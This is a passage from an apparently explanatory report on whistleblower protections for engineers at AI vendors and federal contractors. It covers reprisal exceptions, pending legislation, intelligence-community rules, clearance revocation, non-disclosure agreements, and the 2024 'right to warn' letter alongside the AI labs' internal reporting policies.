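Under both laws, a firm normally cannot excuse a reprisal by saying that a government official asked for it. The exception is a request that "takes the form of a non-discretionary directive," meaning the firm has no choice, and is within the official's legal authority.

Such orders are easy to imagine in government computing, where a contract may let the agency decide who can enter its buildings or use its systems. For example, an engineer might report that a program office is misusing a model. The head of the office could then direct the contractor to take the engineer off the project, and the contractor, with no other work for the engineer, might dismiss them. The contractor can say that it had to obey. The law's remedies are orders against the contractor, even if the official who gave the order is the person the engineer reported.

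An agency needs to be able to remove a contractor's employee who has stolen data or failed a background check without waiting for the firm to agree. But the exception is broader than that need requires, because it applies whatever the official's reason. A narrower rule could let the agency remove the person from the system immediately but require the firm to keep paying them until someone independent had examined the official's motive.

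The inspector general of the agency involved examines reprisal complaints. The engineer can take the original disclosure to Congress or GAO, but not the reprisal complaint. Inspectors general are well placed to investigate because they can demand the agency's records. They must keep a complainant's identity confidential unless the complainant consents to its release, another law requires it, or the investigation makes it necessary.

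Inspectors general are less independent of the president than they were. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general. According to Bureaucracy Times, a Senate committee was due in early December 2026 to consider nominees for inspector general at the Interior and Education departments, NASA and the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying. An engineer whose report embarrasses the White House has reason to worry about who will investigate the reprisal, even though a new inspector general may be fair. The agency's head makes its final decision, so in a defence case the Defense Department would be judging a dismissal that one of its own officials may have requested.

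### The bill that went back to the Senate

Congress is close to removing the exception for official orders through the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act. The Senate passed one version, S. 874, on 29 April 2026, according to U.S. Senate's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2026). It passed another, S. 4631, without objection on 21 May, and Congressional Record's *Senate Floor* (2026) prints the full text of that bill. The House passed its own version, H.R. 5578, by voice vote on 20 July, according to House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Member Robert Garcia and Chairman James Comer Pass Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The House bill's two main sponsors came from opposite parties.

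| | Law now | Senate's S. 4631 | House's H.R. 5578 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprisal that an official orders | Allowed if the order is non-discretionary and within the official's authority | Never allowed | Never allowed |
| Refusing an order to break a law on contracts or grants | Not mentioned | Protected | Protected |
| Contractors and subcontractors themselves | Only their employees | Protected | Protected |
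| Arbitration agreement signed before the dispute | Can keep the case out of court | Cannot | Cannot |
| Contractors of intelligence agencies | Mostly excluded | Included | Mostly excluded |

Both versions would remove any official's authority to ask a firm for a reprisal, so the firm could no longer argue that the order was valid. The agency head could also propose discipline for the official who made the request. This would close the legal gap, but a firm might still have to choose between breaking the law and refusing the official, which could lose it the next contract for reasons nobody writes down.

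Under current law, employees cannot waive their "rights and remedies". David Robertson had worked for a computing contractor at the Department of Veterans Affairs. In 2020 a federal appeals court nevertheless sent his case to arbitration, reasoning that he kept the same rights before an arbitrator. The bill would address this by adding "forum" to what employees cannot waive and by explicitly naming arbitration agreements. This would also matter to the public, since arbitration normally happens in private.

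The protection for refusal is narrower than the protection for reporting. A person who reports needs only a reasonable belief, but the clause on refusal covers an order that "would require" a violation and does not include a belief standard. An engineer who refuses to run a search and then learns that there was a warrant might therefore have no protection, and would have been safer reporting the search.

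The bill would protect contractors and subcontractors themselves, which would help self-employed people, including the tester hired for three months. Companies would also count as "protected individuals", but the bill would probably not have helped Anthropic, because the company refused a contract term that allowed lawful uses and nobody had ordered it to break the law. The remedies also fit companies badly. An agency head can order a contractor to undo a reprisal against a subcontractor, but the section has no equivalent order against an agency that punishes a contractor.

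The bill also would not have solved every problem in the earlier cases. It protects former employees only if they made their disclosure before they left. Richard Roll spoke about Horizon eleven years after leaving Fujitsu, and an American in the same position would still fall outside the definition. The bill would not change the list of permitted recipients, which excludes the press, or the requirement that most reports relate to a contract or grant. It does not mention other transactions.

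S. 4631 reached the House floor on 30 November. Representatives of both parties supported it, and the chair said it had passed by voice vote. Grothman, who had moved the bill, then objected that too few members were present, which postponed the vote. Newsroom America's *House Returns Tuesday to Take Up Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) listed the bill for 1 December. The House passed it the next day without a recorded vote, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Senate Clears Epstein II Without a Vote* (2026).

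The bill is not yet law because the Senate must still agree to the House's amendment. The two chambers are most likely to disagree over contractors who work for intelligence agencies. FedManager's *Congress Approves Expanded Whistleblower Protections for Federal Contractors* noted after the July vote that the House version left out these contractors, whom the Senate had included. If the chambers do not agree on one text before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

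### The order on requests from Congress

While Congress was extending protection for contractors' employees, the president was making it riskier for contractors to answer Congress. The White House issued the executive order *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026) on 20 November, six weeks before Democrats were due to take control of both chambers. It requires contractors to immediately tell the White House and the contracting agency about any congressional request concerning their work for the executive branch or their communications with it. Trump complains in the order that lawmakers have been "harassing private companies", according to Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026).

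Contractors must also withhold whatever the administration considers privileged. Will (2026), in *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, reported that if they don't, agencies should consider ending their contracts or barring them from new ones. Subcontractors' failures count too. Tillipman (2026), in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*, argues that a contractor must now choose between an "existential risk" to its business and a later charge of contempt of Congress. The administration argues that some communications inside the executive branch are confidential, and that Congress should not be able to get them from a contractor when it could not get them from the agency.

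These duties cover how a company responds to a request, so the order as reported puts no duty on an engineer who writes to a senator on their own initiative. A president also cannot cancel a statute by executive order. Members of Congress remain permitted recipients under both reprisal laws, and a firm cannot use a workplace policy to remove an employee's right to report to them.

It is less clear what happens when a committee contacts the engineer first. The committee's letter might count as a request about the contractor's work, especially if it arrives at an office address. A cautious company might tell its staff to send every message from Congress to its lawyers, and employees could easily take that as a ban on speaking to Congress. Companies could prevent this by stating in the same instruction that employees may still make protected disclosures on their own.

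The order may do more harm after the disclosure. A senator who receives an engineer's report will usually want to check it, and the obvious way is to ask the company for the contract, the logs or the names of the people in charge. That request would trigger the notice to the White House, so the administration would learn what Congress was looking for, perhaps before the company had sent any records. A precise question about one system could also reveal the source. Committee staff can reduce that risk by asking for a wider set of records. But if the White House tells the company to withhold them, Congress may be left with one engineer's account that nobody can confirm.

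The order could also cause problems when combined with the exception for official orders. Suppose an agency says an employee gave Congress privileged material and directs the contractor to remove that person. The firm might claim the directive was non-discretionary. The employee could reply that no official has authority to punish a disclosure that a statute protects. That seems the better argument, but under present law a court might have to decide the question. S. 4631 would resolve it in the employee's favour.

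### Suing a vendor for fraud

Vendor staff can also use the False Claims Act when the vendor has deceived the government. Congress passed it in 1863, after suppliers cheated the Union army. It makes a firm liable for three times the government's loss, plus penalties, if the firm knowingly submits a false claim for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, normally 15 to 25 percent if the Justice Department takes over the case and 25 to 30 percent if it does not.

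An AI vendor might, for example, tell a benefits agency that it has tested a fraud detector for wrongful accusations, as the contract requires, and bill the agency for the tests. An engineer who knows that nobody ran them could file a lawsuit. The court keeps the complaint sealed for at least 60 days, and often much longer, while the Justice Department investigates. The engineer would have to show that the lie was material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. If the agency knew that nobody had run the tests and kept paying, the vendor would have a strong defence.

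For the same reason, the Act is little use against misuse by the agency itself. If an official uses a working tool to track a journalist, nobody has sent the government a false bill. A vendor that helps hide the misuse by sending misleading invoices might be liable, but the lawsuit would be about the invoices.

In some ways, the Act protects against reprisal better than the contractor laws do. It covers contractors and agents as well as employees, so a self-employed tester can use it. It protects lawful efforts to stop a fraud, which can include a complaint to a manager. Someone who wins can get the job back with double back pay. The Act also lets the person go directly to court within three years, so the engineer in the example could avoid the 210-day wait if the report concerned fraud against the government.

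Private suits under the Act face a constitutional challenge. In September 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle in Florida dismissed a health care fraud case brought by a doctor, Clarissa Zafirov. Mizelle ruled that a person who sues for the United States exercises executive power and must therefore be appointed as a constitutional officer. Supporters of the Act reply that the first Congresses passed similar laws, and that the person suing holds no office and only pursues a share of the government's claim. Several federal appeals courts had upheld the Act before Mizelle's ruling. The Eleventh Circuit heard arguments in the appeal of Zafirov's case in December 2025.

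If Mizelle's reasoning prevailed, only the Justice Department could bring these fraud cases. An engineer could still send it evidence, but could not continue the case if the department chose not to pursue it, which might happen when the vendor was politically useful. The ban on retaliation should survive such a ruling, because an employee who sues over a dismissal is suing for their own loss, not on behalf of the United States.

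## What changes when the work is secret?

The two contractor laws exclude most work for intelligence agencies. Since 2018, a separate law has covered the private staff who do that work. It lets them report more kinds of misconduct than the ordinary laws, but to fewer people, and it gives them no right to a jury trial over a reprisal. An agency can also end their work without a dismissal, by withdrawing the security clearance they need to handle secrets.

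### The intelligence exclusion

The exclusion has almost the same wording in the general contractor law (U.S. Code, *Public Contracts*) and the defence version (U.S. Code, *Armed Forces*). It applies to firms that work for any part of the intelligence community, which comprises 18 agencies and offices, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the NSA. Employees of these firms lose the ordinary protection for any disclosure about an intelligence agency's activity, and for disclosing anything they discovered while serving an intelligence agency, even if it concerns something else.

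Suppose a firm supplies a chatbot to the Department of Veterans Affairs and a translation model to the NSA. An engineer on the chatbot who has never worked for the NSA hears that NSA analysts are using the translation model to read Americans' messages unlawfully. The ordinary law does not protect the engineer for reporting this. A colleague stationed at the NSA learns that the firm has billed Veterans Affairs for tests nobody ran. The fraud has nothing to do with intelligence, but the ordinary law does not protect a report of it either, because the colleague discovered it while working at the NSA.

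Staff at a firm that does no intelligence work keep the ordinary whistleblower protection, even for a report about the NSA. A firm's first contract with an intelligence agency therefore changes the rights of everyone it employs, and if the contract is secret, most of them will not know that their rights have changed.

The exclusion for secret work mainly takes protection away from people who report carefully, because neither contractor law gives anyone a right to disclose classified information. There is still a case for treating secret work differently, since the ordinary law allows reports to any member of Congress, to GAO or to a court, and a careless report could expose a source.

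### The 1998 route to Congress

An employee whose report falls under the exclusion can still reach Congress through the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which covers contractors' employees as well as officials. The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", which does not include disagreements about policy. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2022), a guide from Congress's research service, lists three kinds of urgent concern. The first is a serious or flagrant problem, abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity that involves classified information. The second is lying to Congress about such an activity or deliberately withholding important facts about it from Congress. The third is punishing someone for reporting an urgent concern.

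The employee takes the complaint to the agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the agency head, who has seven days to pass it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. A credible complaint should therefore reach Congress within three weeks. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or reports it inaccurately, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow the agency's instructions for protecting secrets. The agency will usually know what the complaint is about before Congress does.

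In 2019 a member of the intelligence community used this process to complain about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. Justice Department lawyers decided that the complaint was not an urgent concern because the call was not an intelligence activity, and the acting director of national intelligence did not forward it. Congress learned of the complaint because the inspector general reported the disagreement. In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, which removed that obstacle but made the choice of inspector general more important.

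The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives employees a procedure for reporting but does not forbid employers from retaliating against them, including by dismissal, for using it. No court can review how an agency handles a complaint made under the Act.

### Edward Snowden and the protected channel

In 2013 Edward Snowden worked at the NSA as an employee of Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm. That June, newspapers began publishing classified documents he had given to journalists. The documents revealed, among other things, that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The Justice Department charged him under the Espionage Act, and he has lived in Russia since.

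Critics, including Hillary Clinton, said Snowden would have had protection from reprisal if he had used the proper channels. Snowden said the official channels gave a contractor's employee no protection. The 1998 Act did let him take an urgent concern to an inspector general and then to Congress, but nothing in it would have stopped Booz Allen from dismissing him for doing so. President Obama's October 2012 directive, PPD-19, was the first measure to forbid specific reprisals against intelligence whistleblowers, and it did not mention contractors.

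Congress had also just voted to withdraw a better protection. According to The Intercept, from 2008 the staff of all defence contractors, including those working for the NSA, could challenge a reprisal before a jury. The defence bill for 2013 created the ordinary contractor protection for most of the government but excluded intelligence contractors from it. Snowden's defenders therefore have the stronger argument about reprisal.

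It is harder to say whether the channel would have achieved anything. The intelligence committees already knew about the phone records, and a secret court had approved the collection, so an inspector general could easily have treated his complaint as a disagreement about policy. In 2015, in a lawsuit that depended on his disclosures, a federal appeals court ruled that the collection went beyond what Congress had authorised. The ruling supports his view of the phone programme but does not justify everything he took, much of which concerned spying on foreign targets. No whistleblower law, then or now, protects a person who gives classified documents to a reporter.

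Snowden and the NSA also dispute whether he tried to raise his concerns internally. He says he raised them with more than ten officials, while the NSA released a single email in which he asked its lawyers a question about legal authorities.

In 2015 Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the director of national intelligence, told a conference that protecting contractors was "a little more complicated" than protecting officials. He argued that a contractor's employee does not work for the government, which therefore has no direct authority over whether the firm dismisses them. This is a weak argument for leaving the law as it was, because Congress often limits whom private employers may dismiss, and the ordinary contractor law lets an agency head order a firm to rehire someone.

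Congress had also protected NSA contractors' staff in this way for five years. Shanna Devine of the Government Accountability Project, which campaigns for whistleblowers, told The Intercept that neither the predicted flood of lawsuits nor a rise in leaks had followed. The council of federal inspectors general had proposed extending the protections to every government contractor. Litt's superior, James Clapper, told a Senate hearing that a bill to restore them should "absolutely" go forward. Senator Claire McCaskill introduced that bill in March 2015 and another in October 2017. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief* (2018), the Senate intelligence committee took no further action on either.

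### The 2018 law

Congress finally protected whistleblowers at intelligence contractors in January 2018, in section 110 of Public Law 115-118, which mainly concerned surveillance. Later amendments strengthened the protection. *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, the relevant section of the U.S. Code, now bars managers at both the contractor and the agency from punishing or threatening to punish a contractor's employee for a lawful report.

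| | Ordinary contractor laws | Law for intelligence contractors' staff |
|---|---|---|
| Mismanagement | Must be gross and concern a federal contract or grant | Any mismanagement |
| Breach of the law | Must relate to a federal contract or grant | Any federal law, rule or regulation |
| Reports to Congress | Any member, or a committee's representative | The intelligence committees and their members |
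| Reports to a direct supervisor | Only if the supervisor is responsible for dealing with misconduct | Protected |
| Reports to GAO | Protected | Not listed |
| Reprisal that an official orders | Allowed if the order is non-discretionary and within the official's authority | The same |
| Who enforces it | The agency head, then a federal court | Whoever the president chooses |
| Jury trial | Yes | No |

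The wider range of subjects matters for AI because a tool can work properly and still be abused. An engineer who sees an official use such a tool to track a journalist may struggle under the ordinary law to show that the abuse relates to a contract. At the NSA, the same engineer would need only a reasonable belief that the tracking broke a federal law or was an abuse of authority. The report would still count if the engineer made it aloud, off duty, or to a supervisor who had taken part in the tracking.

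Enforcement is much weaker. The statute requires the president to provide for enforcement and to follow the procedures for officials as closely as possible, but it creates no right to sue. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles most officials' complaints, has no jurisdiction over foreign intelligence. Contractors' employees are unlikely to get a stronger remedy than the agencies' own employees, who have the process set up by PPD-19. Under that process, an inspector general investigates and recommends a remedy, which the agency head must consider but may reject. An employee who has exhausted the process can ask for a review by a panel of inspectors general, but the agency may reject the panel's recommendation too.

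Neither set of rules seems to protect a contractor's employee working for the intelligence branch of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The ordinary laws exclude the whole intelligence community, including that branch, and the 2018 law excludes the FBI. Only the Senate version of the pending contractor bill would let intelligence contractors' staff take whistleblower cases to a jury.

### Losing a clearance instead of a job

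A contractor's employee cannot do classified work without a clearance. If an agency withdraws the clearance, the firm can truthfully say that the contract requires cleared staff and that it has no other work to offer. Nobody has to justify a dismissal, because the employee can no longer do the job.

Federal law forbids officials to withdraw a clearance as a reprisal. The U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* gives an employee 90 days to appeal within the agency, and a directive from the director of national intelligence extends the protection to contractors. But an employee cannot appeal a suspension of up to a year during an investigation, and the agency's head can extend that period by certifying that this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to national security. If an agency suspends a contractor's engineer's clearance on 4 January 2027, the engineer may have to wait until January 2028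 to challenge it. Government employees should, where practicable, be able to keep their jobs during an appeal, but this does not help the engineer, who works for a private firm. A small firm is unlikely to pay someone who cannot work for a year.

Judges rarely intervene in security clearance decisions. In 1988 the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the substance of a decision to deny a clearance. Other courts have since extended that rule. In an opinion by Katsas (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington applied it to Jason Lee, whom the FBI dismissed after he failed three polygraph tests and lost his clearance. Lee alleged discrimination and retaliation for protected speech, but the court held that it could not review even his constitutional claims.

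The rule can also protect a private firm. Dana Johnson, an engineer at Raytheon, worked on a secret Navy programme and told his supervisors he believed the company was deceiving the Navy. By his account, Raytheon retaliated by reporting him to the Navy for suspected security violations. The Navy investigated and revoked his clearance, and Raytheon then dismissed him. Johnson sued under the False Claims Act, which normally lets an employee go straight to court. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that it could not hear the reprisal claim, because it would have to question the government's reasons for revoking the clearance. According to *Fifth Circuit Holds It Lacks Subject Matter Jurisdiction*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, this was apparently the first such ruling in a False Claims Act reprisal case.

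Judge Stephen Higginson warned in dissent that the ruling would "essentially immunize government contractors" when an employee loses a clearance. He has a point. The Egan rule makes sense for the agency's own decision, because a judge is poorly placed to decide whom the government can trust with secrets and an agency cannot undo a leak. It makes less sense when a firm may have prompted that decision by reporting the person who accused it. A court could examine why Raytheon reported Johnson without ordering the Navy to trust him again, although the two questions would be difficult to keep apart.

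Courts elsewhere have been more willing to look at the employer's conduct. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, let an engineer sue Raytheon for discrimination after the government had refused him a clearance. He argued that Raytheon had used the refusal, which he did not challenge, as an excuse, and he had evidence that the company had kept other engineers who lost their clearances. An employee in California therefore has a better chance than one in Texas, provided the job could continue without a clearance.

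### What people sign before they see anything

People who gain access to secrets sign non-disclosure agreements, and many will rely on those agreements to judge what they may report. Congress has tried to make the agreements accurate. Its spending law for 2026, like almost every such law since 1988, forbids agencies to spend money enforcing an employee's agreement unless the agreement contains a set paragraph preserving the right to communicate with Congress and to report misconduct to an inspector general.

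The NSA has not followed this rule consistently. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (18 August 2026) examined five agreements that the agency had written itself. Four did not mention whistleblower protection, and the fifth had some relevant language but not the current paragraph. The paragraph was also missing from five other documents that imposed secrecy but were not called non-disclosure agreements, and from the template for the electronic forms that people accept before they see the most restricted information. The inspector general could not check every agreement because the NSA had no list of them.

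Government Executive's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, requested the review. The NSA accepted all three recommendations and promised to correct the agreements. The failure looks more like disorder than a plan to silence anyone, since the two standard government forms that new NSA employees also sign contained the paragraph, and the agency trains its employees on whistleblowing every year. The problem extends beyond intelligence agencies. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Use of Anti-gag Clauses* found that the nuclear safety regulator's agreements with its employees also broke the law.

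Vendor staff may have received even less information. The NSA review left out agreements written only for people who are not government employees, and the spending law lets agencies tailor those agreements in intelligence work. For example, a standard Justice Department clause, *Intelligence Related Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2016), preserves disclosures to Congress and to authorised officials only if they are "essential to reporting a substantial violation of law". An engineer who reads that could conclude that reporting waste or danger is forbidden, even though the 2018 law protects such reports.

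The administration may soon ask far more officials to sign such agreements. In May 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, which sets employment rules for the civil service, proposed a standard agreement covering confidential information, whether or not it is classified. The agency's director, Scott Kupor, said private firms routinely require the same of employees who handle sensitive data, according to NTD's *Federal Government Floats NDAs for Employees in Leak Crackdown*. The draft states that it does not restrict whistleblowing.

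The plan drew more than 30,000 comments. *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan* (Wagner, 2026) reports critics' warnings that it would violate the First Amendment and discourage whistleblowers. The National Whistleblower Center's *NWC Opposes OPM’s Proposed NDA for Federal Employees* (2026) argues that it would also violate the Whistleblower Protection Act. The draft's exception addresses part of the legal objection, but an official who is unsure whether a concern amounts to misconduct may still say nothing.

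The proposal applies to federal employees, so it would not bind a vendor's engineer, but it could still make the engineer's position worse. An engineer who finds a suspicious search in a log often needs an official to explain its purpose, and an official who has just signed a promise of confidentiality may refuse.

### An AI company's engineer on a classified network

Much of the Defense Department lies outside the intelligence community, even when its work is classified, so an engineer who helps an army supply office use a model on a secret network may still have the ordinary defence protection. If OpenAI signs the separate agreement it would need to serve agencies such as the NSA, its staff will lose that protection for any report about an intelligence agency's activity, even if they never work on that contract.

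Which whistleblower law applies depends largely on which agency is the customer, so an engineer whose work serves more than one agency may not be able to tell. For example, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which belongs to the intelligence community, took over much of Project Maven in 2023, but military commands use the system that grew out of it.

| What the engineer learns | Employer's customer | Protection from reprisal | Can the engineer go to court? |
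|---|---|---|---|
| An army supply office is using a model to track a journalist | The army office; no intelligence agencies | Defence contractor law, if the abuse relates to the contract | Yes, after the agency stage |
| NSA analysts are using a model to track a journalist | The NSA | The 2018 law | No |
| The employer is charging the NSA for tests nobody ran | The NSA | The 2018 law and the False Claims Act | Yes, under the False Claims Act, unless a clearance decision blocks the case |
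| The FBI's intelligence branch is using a model to track a journalist | The FBI's intelligence branch | Apparently none of these laws | No |

Secrecy also limits whom the engineer can ask for help. The 2018 law allows disclosures to a direct supervisor, but it protects only lawful ones. An engineer may not give classified details to a manager who lacks the clearance or has no need to know them. At an AI company, that could rule out the engineer's own manager, most of the legal department and the researchers who trained the model. Those researchers might be the only people able to tell whether a strange output came from a fault or from deliberate misuse. The engineer could tell an inspector general everything, but might have to do so before checking whether the suspicion makes sense.

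AI company staff are in one respect safer than someone in Snowden's position, because a large AI company has plenty of unclassified research for an engineer who loses a clearance. A consulting firm that depends on classified contracts may have no other work for such an employee. If the AI company dismissed the engineer but kept others who had lost access, a court in California could examine its reasons.

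Even if the engineer stays employed, the public loses a witness once an agency withdraws access, because the engineer can no longer see how the agency uses the model or check whether the abuse has stopped. OpenAI could replace the engineer with another cleared researcher and still keep its promise to have researchers "in the loop", and the replacement would probably know why the post was vacant.

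## What did the 2024 "right to warn" letter ask for, and what came of it?

The laws for contractors' staff protect a report only if it concerns a specified subject and goes to a specified recipient. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 4 June 2024) asked the companies building the most advanced AI to promise their employees broader freedom to speak about its risks. Of the letter's 13 signers, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signer to use his name while working for one of these companies. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

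### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, after two years on its governance and safety teams, because he believed the company was putting faster development ahead of safety. OpenAI was then pressing departing employees to sign a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, the agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, risked losing equity they had already earned. The legal scholars Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out that the ban covered criticism based on publicly known facts.

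Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking nearly $2 million, about 85 percent of his family's net worth. He said he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, although he was not yet sure what he would say. He still couldn't reveal its secrets, because he had signed a confidentiality agreement when he joined.

Few outsiders knew about the exit agreements because the people who signed them could not discuss them. On 17 May the news site Vox published an investigation that cited Kokotajlo's refusal. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the threat to take equity back, but Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it. OpenAI later told former employees that it had never cancelled any vested equity, whether or not they had signed; by that account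 Kokotajlo lost nothing, though he could not have known this when he refused.

### The argument and the four requests

Hilton and colleagues argue that AI companies know much about the dangers of their systems that outsiders don't, have only weak duties to tell governments, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments can oversee the companies effectively, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". But confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking, and ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks are not yet regulated.

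The point about the law is a little too broad, since the contractor laws already cover a substantial and specific danger even if it breaks no law. However, a court might not consider a future model's danger specific enough.

The letter asks companies for four things:

1. They should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with pay or equity that a person has already earned.
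2. They should help current and former employees to report risks anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Employees should be able to verify the anonymity instead of taking the company's word for it.
3. They should support open criticism and let employees raise concerns about risks in public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
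4. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Employees would have to use the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed, but until then they could go to the public.

The fourth request is the most demanding for a company, because an employee who is wrong about a danger could still reveal valuable information to a competitor. The letter limits this risk by requiring employees to try other routes first and to avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily. But it does not specify who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and a company that has just rejected an employee's warning will rarely agree with the employee about that.

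Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) criticised the signers for giving few details of what they had seen. The complaint was fair, although confidentiality agreements partly explained the lack of detail. Juliette Powell, who has studied employee protests for years, told TechRepublic that open letters from staff achieve little without public support. She doubted that large technology companies would accept such terms and enforce them.

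### Changes at OpenAI and the complaint to the SEC

OpenAI made its main concession in May 2024, before the letter appeared. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreement and to release former employees from the old ones, unless the clauses also bound the company. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and the press coverage did more to bring about this concession than the letter did. By one estimate that AIWI cites, more than 500 people may have signed the old agreements, but only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them. Anthropic said it had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

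In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained about the agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets and forbids companies to stop people from reporting to it. Their main allegations, quoted in a letter to Altman from the Office of Senator Warren (2024), were that the agreements made no exception for reports to the SEC, required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up rewards that Congress intended for whistleblowers. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent reports to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The SEC has not announced any action.

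OpenAI told senators it had introduced an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024. Warren asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board and whether the company had penalised anyone who used it. The answers would have been better evidence of whether the line worked than its existence alone. The letter also influenced legislation, including a federal AI whistleblower bill and California's SB 53, which requires an internal channel for anonymous reports.

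### The labs' policies, request by request

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024 and revised it in January 2026. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive among the frontier AI companies. Anthropic and xAI said in answers collected for the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that they had policies but kept them private. Anthropic published part of its policy in December 2025, as AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports. The published part covers suspected breaches of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models.

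| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban on criticism; earned equity is safe | Dropped the ban from standard exit agreements in 2024 | Dropped the ban from severance agreements in 2024 | A ban remains in contracts in London |
| Anonymous reports to the board, regulators and an independent body | Anonymous line to the compliance team, which may inform a board committee; staff may go to regulators; no independent body | Published procedure for breaches of its scaling policy | No full public policy as of early 2026 |
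| Open criticism, including in public | Encourages debate inside; outside, protects reports to public authorities | Says secrecy agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety | Some staff say the ban intimidates them |
| Publishing confidential information after other routes fail | Treats media leaks as misconduct, with limited exceptions in the European Union | No known promise | No known promise |

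OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets employees, agents and contract workers report to any public authority, including Congress, without telling the company first. When someone reports suspected misconduct internally, OpenAI investigates and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team instead checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI does not consider a formal investigation. An employee who thinks a well-informed executive has made a dangerous choice may therefore learn only that the executive had the authority to make it.

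AIWI warns that the policy's ban on retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding. If so, an employee OpenAI fired for making a report would still need a statute to sue under.

Google DeepMind had not met even the first request by November 2026. Many employees at its London laboratory had to sign a non-disparagement clause to get the job. Dozens of them joined an internal discussion about the clause, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), a summary of reporting by *The Washington Post*. It is unclear whether Google could enforce the clause in Britain or would try to. One employee said it was meant to intimidate people even if it was unenforceable.

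Outside assessors now compare these policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) included 16 survey questions on whistleblowing. In an earlier edition, Anthropic received 10 out of 10 for stating clearly that secrecy agreements cannot prevent safety whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google received 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies received no points. Google's fairly good mark is hard to reconcile with the London clause. An employee deciding whether to speak will probably give more weight to the contract they signed than to a public assurance.

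### Do employees know and trust the channels?

There is little good evidence on whether lab employees know about these channels or trust them. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal to the labs to publish their policies, reports from interviews that many insiders neither know about the channels nor trust them. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by a private firm, Movchan Agency, in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity.

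It is unclear how many people took part in either the interviews or the survey, so these findings cannot show how common distrust is at the leading labs. The survey also asked about meetings, where everyone can see who is speaking, rather than anonymous channels. AIWI has developed a more relevant survey with Coventry University for staff at six frontier labs and has promised a report.

AIWI has also examined six AI cases with publicly identified whistleblowers. All six people tried internal channels before going outside, and some change at the company followed in each case. Such a list would not include people whose companies dealt with the problem quietly or people who gave up after the first attempt.

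### The dismissals of 2026

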